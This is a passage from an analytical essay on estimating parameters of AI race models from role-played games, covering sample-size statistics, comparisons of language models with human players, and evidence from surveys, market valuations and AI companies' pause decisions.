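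Casting people to fit their roles made little difference. In some of the groups role-playing the steel investment, Green gave the chairman's role to "natural leaders" and the financial roles to people good with numbers. These groups were right in five of eight cases, compared with five of nine for the others. In his thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, Green found that expertise didn't appear to improve forecasts. An AI game with students may therefore predict decisions better than one would expect from its players' credentials, though none of the eight conflicts required technical knowledge of AI.

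Interaction between the players seems to matter more. In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) tested the common advice to stand in the other person's shoes. Their forecasters were 27 naval postgraduate students, whom the researchers counted as experts, and 103 second-year students. The students thought about how each side would see the dispute but didn't act it out, and their forecasts were no more accurate than unaided ones. Groups of novices who acted out the same nine conflicts were right 60 percent of the time. This is a reason to run a game with live rivals even if players only express their picture of a leader, because just asking them what the leader would do might produce a worse forecast.

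### Objections to Green's studies

Green found no evidence that the game theorists built formal models, and in the first study they spent less than 40 minutes on each forecast on average. His studies therefore compare role-players with game theorists who worked quickly from a short description, perhaps without formal models. The studies don't show that role-playing would beat a carefully calibrated race model.

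Commentators on the first study suggested that some conflicts might suit game theory better than others, so Green chose three new conflicts of kinds that game theorists had tried to forecast before. The game theorists' accuracy rose to 39 percent, from 26 percent for the earlier five, but the role-players still reached 63 percent. Green acknowledges that eight conflicts are a small sample, and he may have picked unusual ones because information about them was easy to find.

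For six of the eight conflicts, the list of possible decisions also dates from after the dispute had ended. Knowing the outcome could have influenced the options or the description of the dispute. All the forecasters worked from essentially the same material, so this wouldn't explain the role-players' advantage unless they noticed hints that the others missed. But it could make every method look more accurate than it would be for an unresolved AI dispute, where the eventual outcome may not be on the list.

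Green's collaborator J. Scott Armstrong, who is not the Armstrong of *Racing to the Precipice*, defended the first study in a commentary, *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002). Reviewers had objected that the samples were too small and that different groups had different amounts of time. Armstrong argued that a handful of experts is enough when they are predicting other people's behaviour, and that varying the time shows whether it matters. He also checked whether Green had chosen disputes that were unusually hard for unaided judges, and found that role-playing reduced errors by about half in both the easier and the harder cases.

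These are reasonable answers, but Armstrong was not an independent judge. He and his colleagues had collected 119 of the study's 158 role-play forecasts. He also told Green, with the journal editor's permission, that the article would be accepted if Green responded reasonably to reviewers' substantive concerns. In his reply to the commentators, *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002), Green said a replication by supporters of game theory would be valuable. It would be more convincing than further studies by the same two researchers.

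### Why a correct forecast can hide a wrong preference

Forecasting a decision is easier than recovering the preference behind it, because many preferences lead to the same decision. Green's participants chose their forecasts from short lists, so random guessing was right more than a quarter of the time, whereas D/V could be any positive number.

Suppose a real leader's D/V is 0.5, but the players portray the leader as if it were 0.1. Both ratios are below the cut-off of 0.76, so the players and the leader both go fast, and the forecast is right even though the players' ratio is wrong. If new safety tests then convince everyone that a fast win's chance of ending in disaster is 40 percent, up from 30 percent, the cut-off falls to 0.25. The leader now slows down, but a modeller who relied on the players' ratio would predict that it keeps going fast.

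Errors can also cancel out. Players may underestimate how much a leader fears disaster but overestimate how likely the leader thinks it is, and still choose as the leader would. Anyone can check a forecast once the leader has acted, but a president's D/V never becomes public, so players and modellers get no direct feedback on their estimates of it.

For some purposes, a modeller could skip the parameters and use role-players' decisions directly. To forecast the effect of a treaty, a facilitator could run the same role-play with and without one and compare how many groups race. Armstrong describes such a forecast for a negotiation over journal royalties between the International Institute of Forecasters and the publisher John Wiley. Role-plays gave a 42 percent chance that the contract would end, unaided judgement gave 12 percent, and the contract did end. One outcome can't show that 42 percent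 was the right probability, but the role-play forecast would have been a more useful warning.

However, each forecast applies only to the situation people played. A modeller with a good estimate of D/V could work out what a leader would do under many treaties, while a facilitator would need new role-plays for each treaty. Green also did not test any decision about an AI race. Researchers could do so by role-playing decisions due within a few months, such as whether two governments will sign a particular agreement or whether a company will delay a model, and recording the forecasts before the outcome is known. This would also prevent hindsight from influencing the list of options.

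## How much a few dozen sessions can tell

Role briefs and wording can push an estimate in one direction. Chance adds a separate error, which is large when a modeller has only a few dozen sessions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied 43 games, which is a small sample for estimating a parameter, even though it is a big collection for a role-played game.

### Margins of error

Suppose a share p of n independent sessions contain some event, such as a broken treaty. The 95 percent margin of error is about

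1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

If the event happens in half of 43 sessions, the margin of error is 15 percentage points either way, so the underlying rate could be anywhere from 35 to 65 percent. If it happens in half of the 17 games with documentation forms, the margin is 24 points.

These margins become very wide when a modeller converts them into a parameter. Suppose one team per session faces the choice and half of 43 teams go fast. Under the simple decision rule, with V set to 1 and choice precision λ fixed at 5.2 as in the earlier logit example, the best estimate of D/V is 0.76, but the range is 0.07 to 1.5. With 17 sessions, the upper end rises to 1.9 and the lower end falls below zero, so the modeller couldn't rule out that players gave disaster no weight. A real analysis would also have to estimate λ, which would widen both ranges.

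Results close to zero or 100 percent are more precise. For example, no team delayed the final deployment over safety in any of the 43 sessions. If 7 percent of sessions produced such a delay, 43 sessions would contain none only about 4 percent of the time, so the true rate is probably below 7 percent for groups and rules like these.

Comparing two versions of a game takes many more sessions. Suppose a new treaty rule raises the share of sessions in which everyone complies from 30 to 50 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the change, a researcher needs about

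(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.2² ≈ 90

sessions of each version. The 43 games took almost four years, so 180 would take about 16 years at the same pace.

Splitting 43 sessions between the two versions would give only about a 27 percent chance of detecting a true 20-point change. The observed difference would have to be at least about 30 points to be statistically significant, so a researcher who detected the change would overestimate it by at least half. Forty-odd sessions are enough only for very large effects, such as a rise from 20 to 60 percent.

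Asking the same team about both treaty rules requires far fewer sessions. A facilitator could secretly ask the US team whether it would comply under each rule, in random order, and then apply one of them. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.5, about 45 sessions in total would be enough to detect the change from 30 to 50 percent. But teams may try to make their two answers look consistent, or guess what the researcher is testing.

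### Why ten players are not ten observations

Players in a session share its history, so their choices aren't independent. Intelligence Rising sessions outside conferences usually had 8 to 12 players, so 43 games would include about 430 players but provide fewer independent observations. If one player convinces the others in the second turn that China is cheating, the resulting crisis affects everyone's choices for the rest of the game.

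Statisticians measure this dependence with the within-session correlation ρ, which is 0 if players in the same session are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they all do the same thing. With m players per session, the number of independent observations is the number of players divided by

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With ten players per game and a ρ of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so 430 players carry about as much information as 78 independent ones. Doubling the number of players in each game would raise that figure only to 82, while doubling the number of games would raise it to 156. If ρ were 0.1, the same 430 players would carry about as much information as 226 independent ones. Calculating the actual ρ for Intelligence Rising would require a log of individual choices.

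The paid race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han does allow a rough calculation. In their preregistered regression, the standard deviation between pairs is 0.81 on the logit scale, after accounting for players' previous moves. The noise in a single decision has a variance of π²/3, or 3.29, on that scale, so the correlation between two decisions in the same pair is about

0.81² / (0.81² + 3.29) ≈ 0.17.

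The 172 pairs made 2,888 decisions, an average of 16.8 each. This makes the divisor about 3.6, so the decisions carry about as much information as roughly 800 independent ones.

This affects how to read the experiment's main result, that people played Unsafe almost equally often at 60 and 90 percent maximum risk. About 250 of the 800 effective decisions come from the 60 percent version and 325 from the 90 percent version, so the difference in Unsafe play has a margin of error of about 8 points. The higher risk could have reduced Unsafe play by 7 points without the experiment detecting it. The simple logit model fitted earlier predicted a 5-point drop, so its error at 90 percent may be partly chance. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they didn't design the study to detect a difference as small as the one they observed.

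### Facilitators, changing rules and missing records

The sessions may not be independent either. The three facilitators of Intelligence Rising ran 20, 19 and 15 of the games, some of them jointly. They differed in how they resolved events such as the nationalisation of a company, so games with the same facilitator probably resemble one another. If the correlation between such games is only 0.1, the 43 games provide about as much information as 18 independent ones. At that correlation, even thousands of games with the same three facilitators would provide no more information than 30 independent ones.

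That limit applies to estimating how often something happens. In an experiment comparing two versions of the game, each facilitator could run both, and the effects of most of their habits would cancel out.

The game and its players also changed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues made small changes to the rules as they learned from each other, but kept the core rules of the online version. They sensibly left out games that used a "policy tree", a major 2023 addition that made it a different game. But they combined online sessions with the more engaging in-person ones, and they noticed players' knowledge of AI risk growing over the four years. An average across all 43 games may therefore not describe the players of any particular year.

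Missing records could cause a larger error. Facilitators may have been more likely to fill in the optional form after a dramatic game. Suppose 13 of the 43 games included a betrayal, and facilitators documented 8 of those but only 9 of the other 30. Betrayals would then appear in 47 percent of the documented games but only 30 percent of all games. If 9 of the 17 forms mention a betrayal and we assume nothing about the 26 games without forms, the share across all 43 games could be anywhere from 21 to 81 percent.

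Even with complete forms, a researcher could easily find patterns that aren't there. Each form ranks eleven themes, and comparing online and in-person games on all eleven at the usual 5 percent threshold would give about a 43 percent chance of at least one "significant" difference even if none existed (assuming the themes are independent). Announcing in advance which comparison matters most would avoid this problem.

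Selective reporting is a problem for strategy games in general. PolicyEd, an educational site of the Hoover Institution, notes that organisations have changed the rules of games to influence outcomes and leaked results that helped their cause. According to Reddie's slides for ISODARCO (2024), a school on disarmament and conflict research, wargame data are also often closed to outsiders, and organisations often treat game designs as intellectual property. A modeller who collects published results may therefore see an unrepresentative set of games and be unable to check them.

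### The dispute over counting outcomes

One response to these problems is to run far more games under much tighter control. *Next-generation wargames* (Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues, *Science*, 2018) sets out such a programme. Oberholtzer, Doll and colleagues replied in a 2019 letter to the journal, *Applying wargames to real-world policies*, and Reddie's team published a response. The exchange is part of a broader disagreement over whether counting outcomes is a good use of a game.

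The best argument for counting results across many games is that a single game can't show what caused its result. Goldblum and Reddie (2023) point out in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming* that a game played once shows only one possible future. They would test whether hypersonic weapons make a nuclear first strike more likely by running many games with the weapons and many without, assigning players at random and keeping everything else the same.

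Goldblum and Reddie also object to having designers decide what happens after each move, because designers could steer a game towards the result a sponsor wants. SIGNAL, their nuclear escalation game, has fixed rules, and its online version records every action automatically. In *Experimental Wargames to Address the Complexity—Scarcity Gap*, Lakkaraju, Reinhardt and colleagues (2020) report 44 board games from four events within about four months, nearly the same number as in the Intelligence Rising study, and around 500 online games. If all 500 had used the same version of the game, the margin of error on a 50 percent result would be about 4 percentage points.

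Lakkaraju and colleagues want to use such data to calibrate models of conflict. In the board games, for example, early conflict seemed to lead to more conflict later, which suggests that simulated countries need a memory of past rounds. The researchers want to detect how behaviour changes when one condition changes, but they don't expect the game to predict how real leaders will behave. They consider it an open empirical question whether non-experts respond like military officers.

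Recruiting enough players is difficult. Whetzel, Fabian and Lakkaraju (2021) report in *Experiences with SIGNAL* that players complained about waiting several minutes for a game to start. Each game needed only three people, but an audience of thousands was too small to guarantee that three would be online at once. Team members took turns at "play duty", joining when someone was waiting for opponents. Most of the sessions used for research came from paid participants.

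The best argument against counting is that it discards what games do well. War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* advises decision-makers to use another method if they want a number. Games are better at revealing how people understand a problem and which options they notice, and revealing these takes far fewer sessions than measuring a rate. If only 5 percent of groups would think of a certain strategy, 43 sessions have an 89 percent chance of revealing it at least once. A modeller who sees a runner-up attack the leader's data centre even once learns that the race model may need a third option besides fast and slow.

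Tighter control also has drawbacks, as the wargamer's trilemma suggests. In *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL*, Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that SIGNAL lacks the discussions with professional policymakers that often make seminar games valuable. Players can negotiate freely, but they must choose their military and economic actions from a fixed set. A player in a similar AI game could not nationalise a company unless the designer had included that option.

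Also, more sessions reduce only the random error. Suppose real leaders would race 40 percent of the time in some situation, but players race 60 percent of the time because little is at stake. A researcher with 500 sessions would report a range of 56 to 64 percent, and would be more confident in the wrong answer than a researcher with 17 sessions.

The two sides disagree less than the exchange suggests. Goldblum and Reddie accept that free-form games are useful for teaching and exploration, and object only when people treat them as evidence about causes or probabilities. Letchford and colleagues present SIGNAL as a complement to traditional games. They cite an International Institute for Strategic Studies tabletop exercise on an AI arms race as an example of a game built mainly for exploration.

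Free-form games are good for deciding which actors and options to include in a race model, but Goldblum and Reddie have the stronger argument when the goal is to estimate a numerical parameter.

An article on experimental wargames in War on the Rocks recommends the compromise of running a small number of games with and without the feature of interest and looking for trends, without statistical tests. This is a reasonable way to find hypotheses, but trends often appear by chance in small samples. If an event happens in 40 percent of games whether or not the feature is present, two sets of five games will still differ by at least two games, or 40 percentage points, a third of the time.

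### Language models as extra players

SIGNAL's software could replace a player who lost their connection with a computer-controlled one. Language models could fill every seat, which would make thousands of sessions affordable. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, tested how closely language models resemble people. They had seven models play the game from the paid race experiment and compared 420 individual records of play, 60 per model, with those of 340 human participants.

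Over the first five rounds, people played Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 5 played Unsafe 22 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 5 did so 33 percent of the time. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54 percent.

A model can match the human average and still play differently from people. Pham and colleagues trained a separate statistical model for each group to predict a player's next move from five facts, including the rival's last move and the gap between the players. The last column of the table shows the share of predictive weight given to the rival's last move. The other columns show the share of Unsafe moves at each maximum risk. The human shares come from the original experiment.

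| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk | Weight of rival's last move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 64% | 56% | 56% | 48% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% | 34% |

GPT-5.4-nano plays Unsafe roughly as often as people do at all three risk levels, but its choices seem to depend little on what its rival does. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rival's last move has a weight of 51 percent, close to the human figure, but the model plays Unsafe less than half as often as people do. These weights are rough, since the predictions for people and for GPT-5.4-nano were only slightly better than guessing. Still, a modeller who used GPT-5.4-nano to calibrate how companies react to rivals would probably conclude that they hardly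 react.

Language models' responses to risk also vary too much for the models to replace people yet, even in experiments that only measure a change between two conditions. When the maximum risk rises from 10 to 60 percent, Unsafe play falls by 8 points among people, by 28 points for Gemini 3 Flash, and not at all for GPT-5-nano. It also falls by 8 points for GPT-5.4-nano, but each of that model's figures comes from just 20 players in ten races, and nobody could have known beforehand which model would match people.

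Claude Opus 5 plays Unsafe in nearly every round at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. A player who wanted to maximise average earnings, and expected the rival to do the same, would play in a similar way. A modeller would therefore infer a very high choice precision, λ. If the model chose Unsafe 3 percent of the time at 60 percent risk, where Unsafe earns 10.4 units less than Safe against a Safe rival, λ would be about 0.33. The comparable estimate for people was 0.011, about 30 times lower. More capable models may play the game better and resemble people even less.

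An algorithm sorted 87 percent of the study's 760 records into eleven common patterns of play. All eleven occurred among people, but every record from Claude Opus 5 and 93 percent of those from Claude Sonnet 5 fell into just two, in which both players start by choosing Safe. A race model calibrated on either Claude model's choices would leave out the minority of reckless players, who could matter most.

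This lack of variety also limits how much extra sessions can add. Repeated games by one model resemble many answers from the same person. If two records from the same model have a correlation of 0.5, the 420 records carry about as much information as 14 independent ones, and a million more from the same seven models would not raise that number above 14. Each model also played against a copy of itself, whereas people played against strangers.

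A researcher could try to create variety by giving models different personalities. Pham and colleagues did this with six descriptions, from very cautious to very risk-seeking, based on the gambles in the human experiment. Switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-seeking raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, but people's own choices of gamble barely predicted how they played. A modeller could produce almost any average by choosing the right mix of personalities, so a match with the human average would not be evidence of anything.

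Some models may also misunderstand the game. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, with 685 questions and exercises. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 percent of the time. In another test, they replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q and presented the game through different stories. The model played differently depending on the story when P meant Safe, but not when Q did, although the rules were identical.

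These errors are weak evidence about larger models, which probably track a short race much better. But they are a good reason to test any model's understanding before interpreting its choices. A person who confused the rules this way would probably have failed the original experiment's comprehension test.

Pham and colleagues don't treat model play as a replacement for human data, and their results support that decision. Models are more useful for testing a game before paying for 180 human sessions. A designer could have several models play it to find confusing instructions, broken software or a loophole such as losing on purpose to avoid a setback.

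Researchers could test whether models could eventually do more by having them play a new version of a game, publishing the predicted change in behaviour, and then running the same version with people. If one model's predictions were accurate across many changes to the game, its sessions could reduce the number of human sessions needed to study the next change. Matching only the original race experiment would not be enough, because its results are public and may be in the model's training data.

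## Other evidence on the same parameters, and how to combine it with game data

A modeller can't learn how closely players resemble the leaders they stand in for by running more sessions, with people or language models. That requires evidence from outside the games, and each kind helps estimate a different parameter.

| Evidence | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys | Beliefs about the risk of disaster | Questions are rarely about a specific choice |
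| Choice experiments | D/V and the safety-speed exchange rate | Choices are hypothetical |
| Spending and company valuations | V in dollars | Almost no information about D |
| Decisions by AI companies | Reactions to rivals | Beliefs, values and constraints are mixed together |
| Role-played games | Missing options and reactions | Low stakes and unknown beliefs |
| Paid experiments | Choice precision and reactions | The designer sets V and D |

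### Surveys and choice experiments

Surveys of AI researchers put the median chance of a catastrophe at 5 to 10 percent, according to Gan. But the survey questions are about AI in general, while a race model depends on how much riskier it is to go fast than to go slow. Someone who thinks a win has a 12 percent chance of ending in disaster after going fast and an 8 percent chance after going slow might answer "10 percent". So might someone whose figures are 30 and 4 percent, if they expect most developers to go slow. With the chances of winning from the simple decision rule, the first person should go fast if D/V is below 4.8, and the second only if it is below 0.55. Surveys for race models should therefore include questions about both cases.

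Opinion polls are even harder to convert into parameters. In a Pew poll in February 2026, 63 percent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent said too slowly. Someone who would accept a one-month delay and someone who would accept a ten-year delay could both have answered "too quickly".

A choice experiment presents the trade-off directly. Each respondent chooses between pairs of imaginary national AI strategies. One strategy might have a 49 percent chance of a safe win and a 21 percent chance of disaster, and the other 36 and 4 percent. The researcher varies these percentages from pair to pair and fits a logit model to the choices. Suppose each extra percentage point of safe-win probability adds 0.05 to a strategy's score, and each point of disaster risk subtracts 0.20. Then D/V is 4, and respondents accept at most a quarter of a point of disaster risk for each extra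 point of safe-win probability. About 6 percent of them would choose the first strategy in the example.

This design avoids one of the main problems with role-played games, because the researcher states the probabilities instead of guessing what people had in mind. But respondents may not accept the stated probabilities. An official who privately thinks the risk is 20 percent may still use that figure after reading "4 percent". Respondents may also treat 4 and 8 percent as nearly the same. If they react to each percentage point of risk only half as strongly as they would on reflection, the estimate of D/V falls from 4 to 2. And because their answers have no consequences, respondents can choose whatever looks responsible.

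Choice experiments would be particularly useful alongside games. A facilitator could give players the questions before a session, and a researcher could put the same questions to officials or AI executives. If the players' answers implied a D/V of 2 and the officials' answers a D/V of 4, the modeller could use this gap to adjust the game's estimate. The adjustment assumes that the two groups would also differ this way in the game, which is uncertain but better than assuming they don't differ. The questions would also take only a few minutes of an official's time, while a game would take four hours.

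### Spending and valuations

Market data provide better evidence than games of how large V is in dollars. If a company spends money to improve its chance of winning, V must be at least the amount spent divided by the improvement. OpenAI's operating loss grew from $9.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $12.3 billion in the second, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu [刘], 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Yicai. If a loss of $12.3 billion raised the company's chance of winning by 2 percentage points, V would have to be at least $615 billion, and if it raised the chance by 10 points, at least $123 billion. Nobody outside the company knows which figure its managers believe, and some of the money paid for products that would be worth having even if a rival won.

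A company's market value gives a similar estimate. Suppose investors value a lab at $1 trillion and think it would be worth $200 billion if it lost the race. If they give it a 40 percent chance of winning, V is $800 billion divided by 0.4, or $2 trillion. With a 20 percent chance, V is $4 trillion.

We can learn very little about D from prices, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares. In this example, a disaster that destroyed the lab would cost them only $200 billion more than losing the race, so their D/V would be 0.1 if V is $2 trillion. Because this is far below the 0.76 cut-off in the simple decision rule, a manager who acted only for shareholders would go fast, though the same manager might value a disaster very differently as a parent or a citizen. The risk of extinction may also barely affect prices, even if investors take it seriously, because no investor can collect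 on a bet that everyone dies.

Governments have no share price, and their V includes military and political advantages that markets don't price. But market estimates of V are useful for setting penalties on companies. A $10 billion fine is a serious deterrent if winning is worth $50 billion, but a minor expense if winning is worth $2 trillion.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Decisions by AI companies are the hardest to interpret, but they have a big advantage over all of this other evidence, since the companies are the real racers and have real money at stake.

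The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. A modeller could explain the change by inferring that Anthropic had come to value winning more or fear disaster less, but there are at least three other explanations.

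If unclear evidence changes a company's beliefs about risk, the company can become less willing to stop even if its D/V stays the same. Anthropic (2026) said it was much harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high, and longer studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

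Another is the belief that rivals make stopping more dangerous than racing. An actor who believes this will race however large D is. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the world could end up less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive put it more bluntly, saying that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

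The last is a constraint. Anthropic cited a RAND report that judged the highest standard of security for model weights, the files that contain a trained model, to be "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. We can't infer a developer's preferences from its failure to meet a standard that is impossible to meet. Anthropic also blamed a political climate that favoured competitiveness over safety rules, which made governments less likely to hold its rivals to the same standard.

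These reasons are plausible, but a company that mainly wanted more revenue could have published the same ones. The decision is consistent with either a high D and pessimism about rivals or a low D and good public relations.

The new policy is more informative about how Anthropic might react to rivals. An appendix lists two situations in which Anthropic will delay development and deployment. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed to make a strong case that the risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can already make such a case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic makes no such promise for a close race against careless rivals. The appendix was still in the contents of the July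 2026 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

A modeller could turn this into a reaction rule in which a simulated lab slows down when it is far ahead or when every rival is demonstrably careful, and otherwise keeps going. The policy doesn't specify how many months count as a significant lead or how long a delay the company would tolerate, so the modeller would have to try several values. Anthropic also might not keep to the policy, since it has already replaced one earlier promise.

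### OpenAI's pauses and its proposal for limits

OpenAI gave up some speed in 2026. In August, it began a two-week pause in reinforcement-learning training of the newest models it planned to release, and it was still holding back its largest planned run when Liu reported on the pause. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company also moved resources towards safety. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that in September the company paused training of its most advanced models and then delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its researchers' concerns.

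A pause that sets a lab back is better evidence than a promise, but it gives only a lower bound on D/V, and the bound depends on what the lab believed. Suppose a pause lowers the lab's chance of a safe win by 1 percentage point. If the lab thinks the pause also lowers the chance of disaster by 2 points, choosing to pause implies that D/V is above 0.5. If it thinks the reduction is only 0.1 points, D/V must be above 10.

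The pause may also have been a smaller sacrifice than it seems. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in early September, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was discussing a voluntary pause with staff. A lab that can't run every project anyway gives up less by stopping one. Some commenters quoted by Liu suspected that labs could use safety pauses to explain away disappointing training runs, which outsiders can't easily distinguish from dangerous ones. If a run was failing, the lab gave up nothing by stopping it, so the choice isn't evidence about D/V.

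OpenAI has estimated that monitoring its models takes about 20 percent of the computing power used for the monitored work, with large differences between tasks. To infer how the company trades computing power against safety, a modeller would also need to know how much it thinks monitoring reduces the risk.

On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and companies would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or include a penalty. Altman and Brockman do say in the proposal that the September pause came "at a real competitive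 cost".

Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. This compares never building with a certain loss of control, so anyone who thinks losing control is worse than not building can agree, including someone with a D/V of 0.01. The statement therefore doesn't show that their D is very large. For a race model, we need to know whether they would accept a 10 percent risk, which we can't infer from the statement.

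A lab also gives up little by proposing a limit until others accept it. It might propose one because it fears disaster, or because it is falling behind and wants its rivals to slow down. Liu reports that investors were disappointed with OpenAI's second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, when Anthropic had made more than $11.5 billion. *People must remain in control of the future*, the OpenAI statement that contains the proposal, describes AI development from commercial, national and human perspectives, and V could differ for each.

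A specific offer would be more revealing. If the companies were negotiating over a limit that would delay everyone's next model by three months, each company's answer would bound what it would give up for safety if its rivals did the same. A modeller could prepare by having role-players negotiate over the same limit.

### A calibrated race with few measurements

Gan's model of three racing labs is an example of what a modeller can build without this evidence. It covers the period from the arrival of an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to the arrival of one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Its main inputs come from the following sources.

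| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project's worked example |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project's worked example |
| Chance of catastrophe after a 12-month pause | 40% | AI Futures Project's figure for strict regulation, which Gan applies to a pause |
| Number of labs | 3 | AI Futures Project's worked example |
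| Share of computing power for capability research | 50% | Imposed |
| Discount rate | 0.25% a month | Assumed |
| Prize as a share of the labs' total value | 50% | Assumed |
| Contest sensitivity | 0.075 per month | Fitted to the 50% research share |

Contest sensitivity, κ, determines how much a head start helps. If κ is 0.075, a lab a year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 percent if all three were tied.

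A lab in the model accepts one more month of delay only if this lowers the cumulative hazard by at least

N·r + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r is the discount rate and π is the prize's share of the labs' total value. The first term is N times the discount rate because each lab counts only one Nth of the danger that its own speed adds. The second is the advantage of a head start over the other labs. With the values above, the sum is 0.0075 + 0.075, or 0.0825. Under a common rule for all the labs, nobody gains a head start and the labs count all of the danger, so the threshold falls to 0.0025. This is why the common rule stretches the dangerous period from 18 months to 69. It also cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 6.

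The assumed prize share implies a value for D/V. In the model, a lab that loses safely keeps its ordinary business, the winner also gets the prize, and a catastrophe destroys everything. Relative to losing safely, a lab gains the prize (V) by winning and loses its ordinary business (D) in a catastrophe. If the prize is half of the three labs' total value, it is worth three times one lab's business, so D/V is 1/3. Gan also varied the prize share while keeping κ fixed, and the same conversion gives D/V for each of those results.

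| Prize share | Implied D/V | Research share when racing | Chance of catastrophe when racing | Chance of catastrophe under the common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.11 | 95% | 81% | 6% |
| 50% | 0.33 | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| 25% | 1 | 8% | 49% | 6% |

The racing labs are very sensitive to D/V, as in the simple decision rule. But the common rule leads to much lower risk in every row, so someone choosing only between the two wouldn't need to know D/V.

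Observing the labs' research share would identify only the product of the two parameters in the second term, κπ. A prize half as large that depends twice as much on arriving early would produce the same share. To separate the parameters, a modeller would need other evidence about one of them. Company valuations might give a rough idea of the prize, and past sales might show how quickly customers switch to a better model.

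Gan attributes racing to the advantage of a head start and to each lab's failure to count all the danger from its own speed. The share of the added catastrophe risk due to the head start depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the head-start advantage first closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it second closes only 39 percent of the original gap. The two causes multiply each other, so neither figure is the true share. Their average is 65 percent, and it falls to 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75.

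If the model's figure is below about 12 percent, no value of κ makes labs choose the 50 percent research share, because they would race harder than that even without a prize for speed. The researchers' median estimates of 5 to 10 percent fall below this threshold. Gan points out that the model's figure should be higher than such general estimates because it assumes a full-speed race. That defence is fair, but it also shows how useful a survey with separate questions about fast and slow development could be.

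The model also gives reason to doubt voluntary measures. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that covers safety controls and audits but doesn't limit the speed of AI development. If audits led every lab to raise the share of its computing power it uses for safety from 5 to 25 percent, labs in the model would respond by racing harder, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 percent. If one lab alone slowed to the common rule's pace, the chance would fall to 57 percent.

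The common rule's numbers are hard to take literally. The rule has labs put only 0.06 percent of their computing power into capability research, which almost stops it. The model also leaves out foreign rivals and what customers lose by waiting almost six years. If the rule can delay the labs by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe is 47 percent, which is still well below 75 percent but far above 6 percent.

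### Giving game data a smaller weight

A modeller can still use weak game data to set starting assumptions, if the data get less weight than direct observations would. Suppose that 30 of 43 game sessions end in a race, and the modeller wants to know how often real leaders would race in the same situation. The modeller begins with a flat prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally plausible.

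A Beta distribution is a standard way to describe such uncertainty. It has two parameters, a and b, and its mean is a/(a + b). The flat prior is Beta(1,1). Each session with a race adds 1 to a, and each session without one adds 1 to b, so the 43 sessions give Beta(31,14), with a mean of 0.69. To discount the data, the modeller multiplies each addition by a weight w. With w = 0.1, the sessions add 3 to a and 1.3 to b, which gives Beta(4.0,2.3).

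| Weight | Distribution | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(31,14) | 0.69 | 0.55 to 0.81 |
| 0.5 | Beta(16,7.5) | 0.68 | 0.48 to 0.85 |
| 0.1 | Beta(4.0,2.3) | 0.63 | 0.26 to 0.93 |
| 0 | Beta(1,1) | 0.50 | 0.03 to 0.98 |

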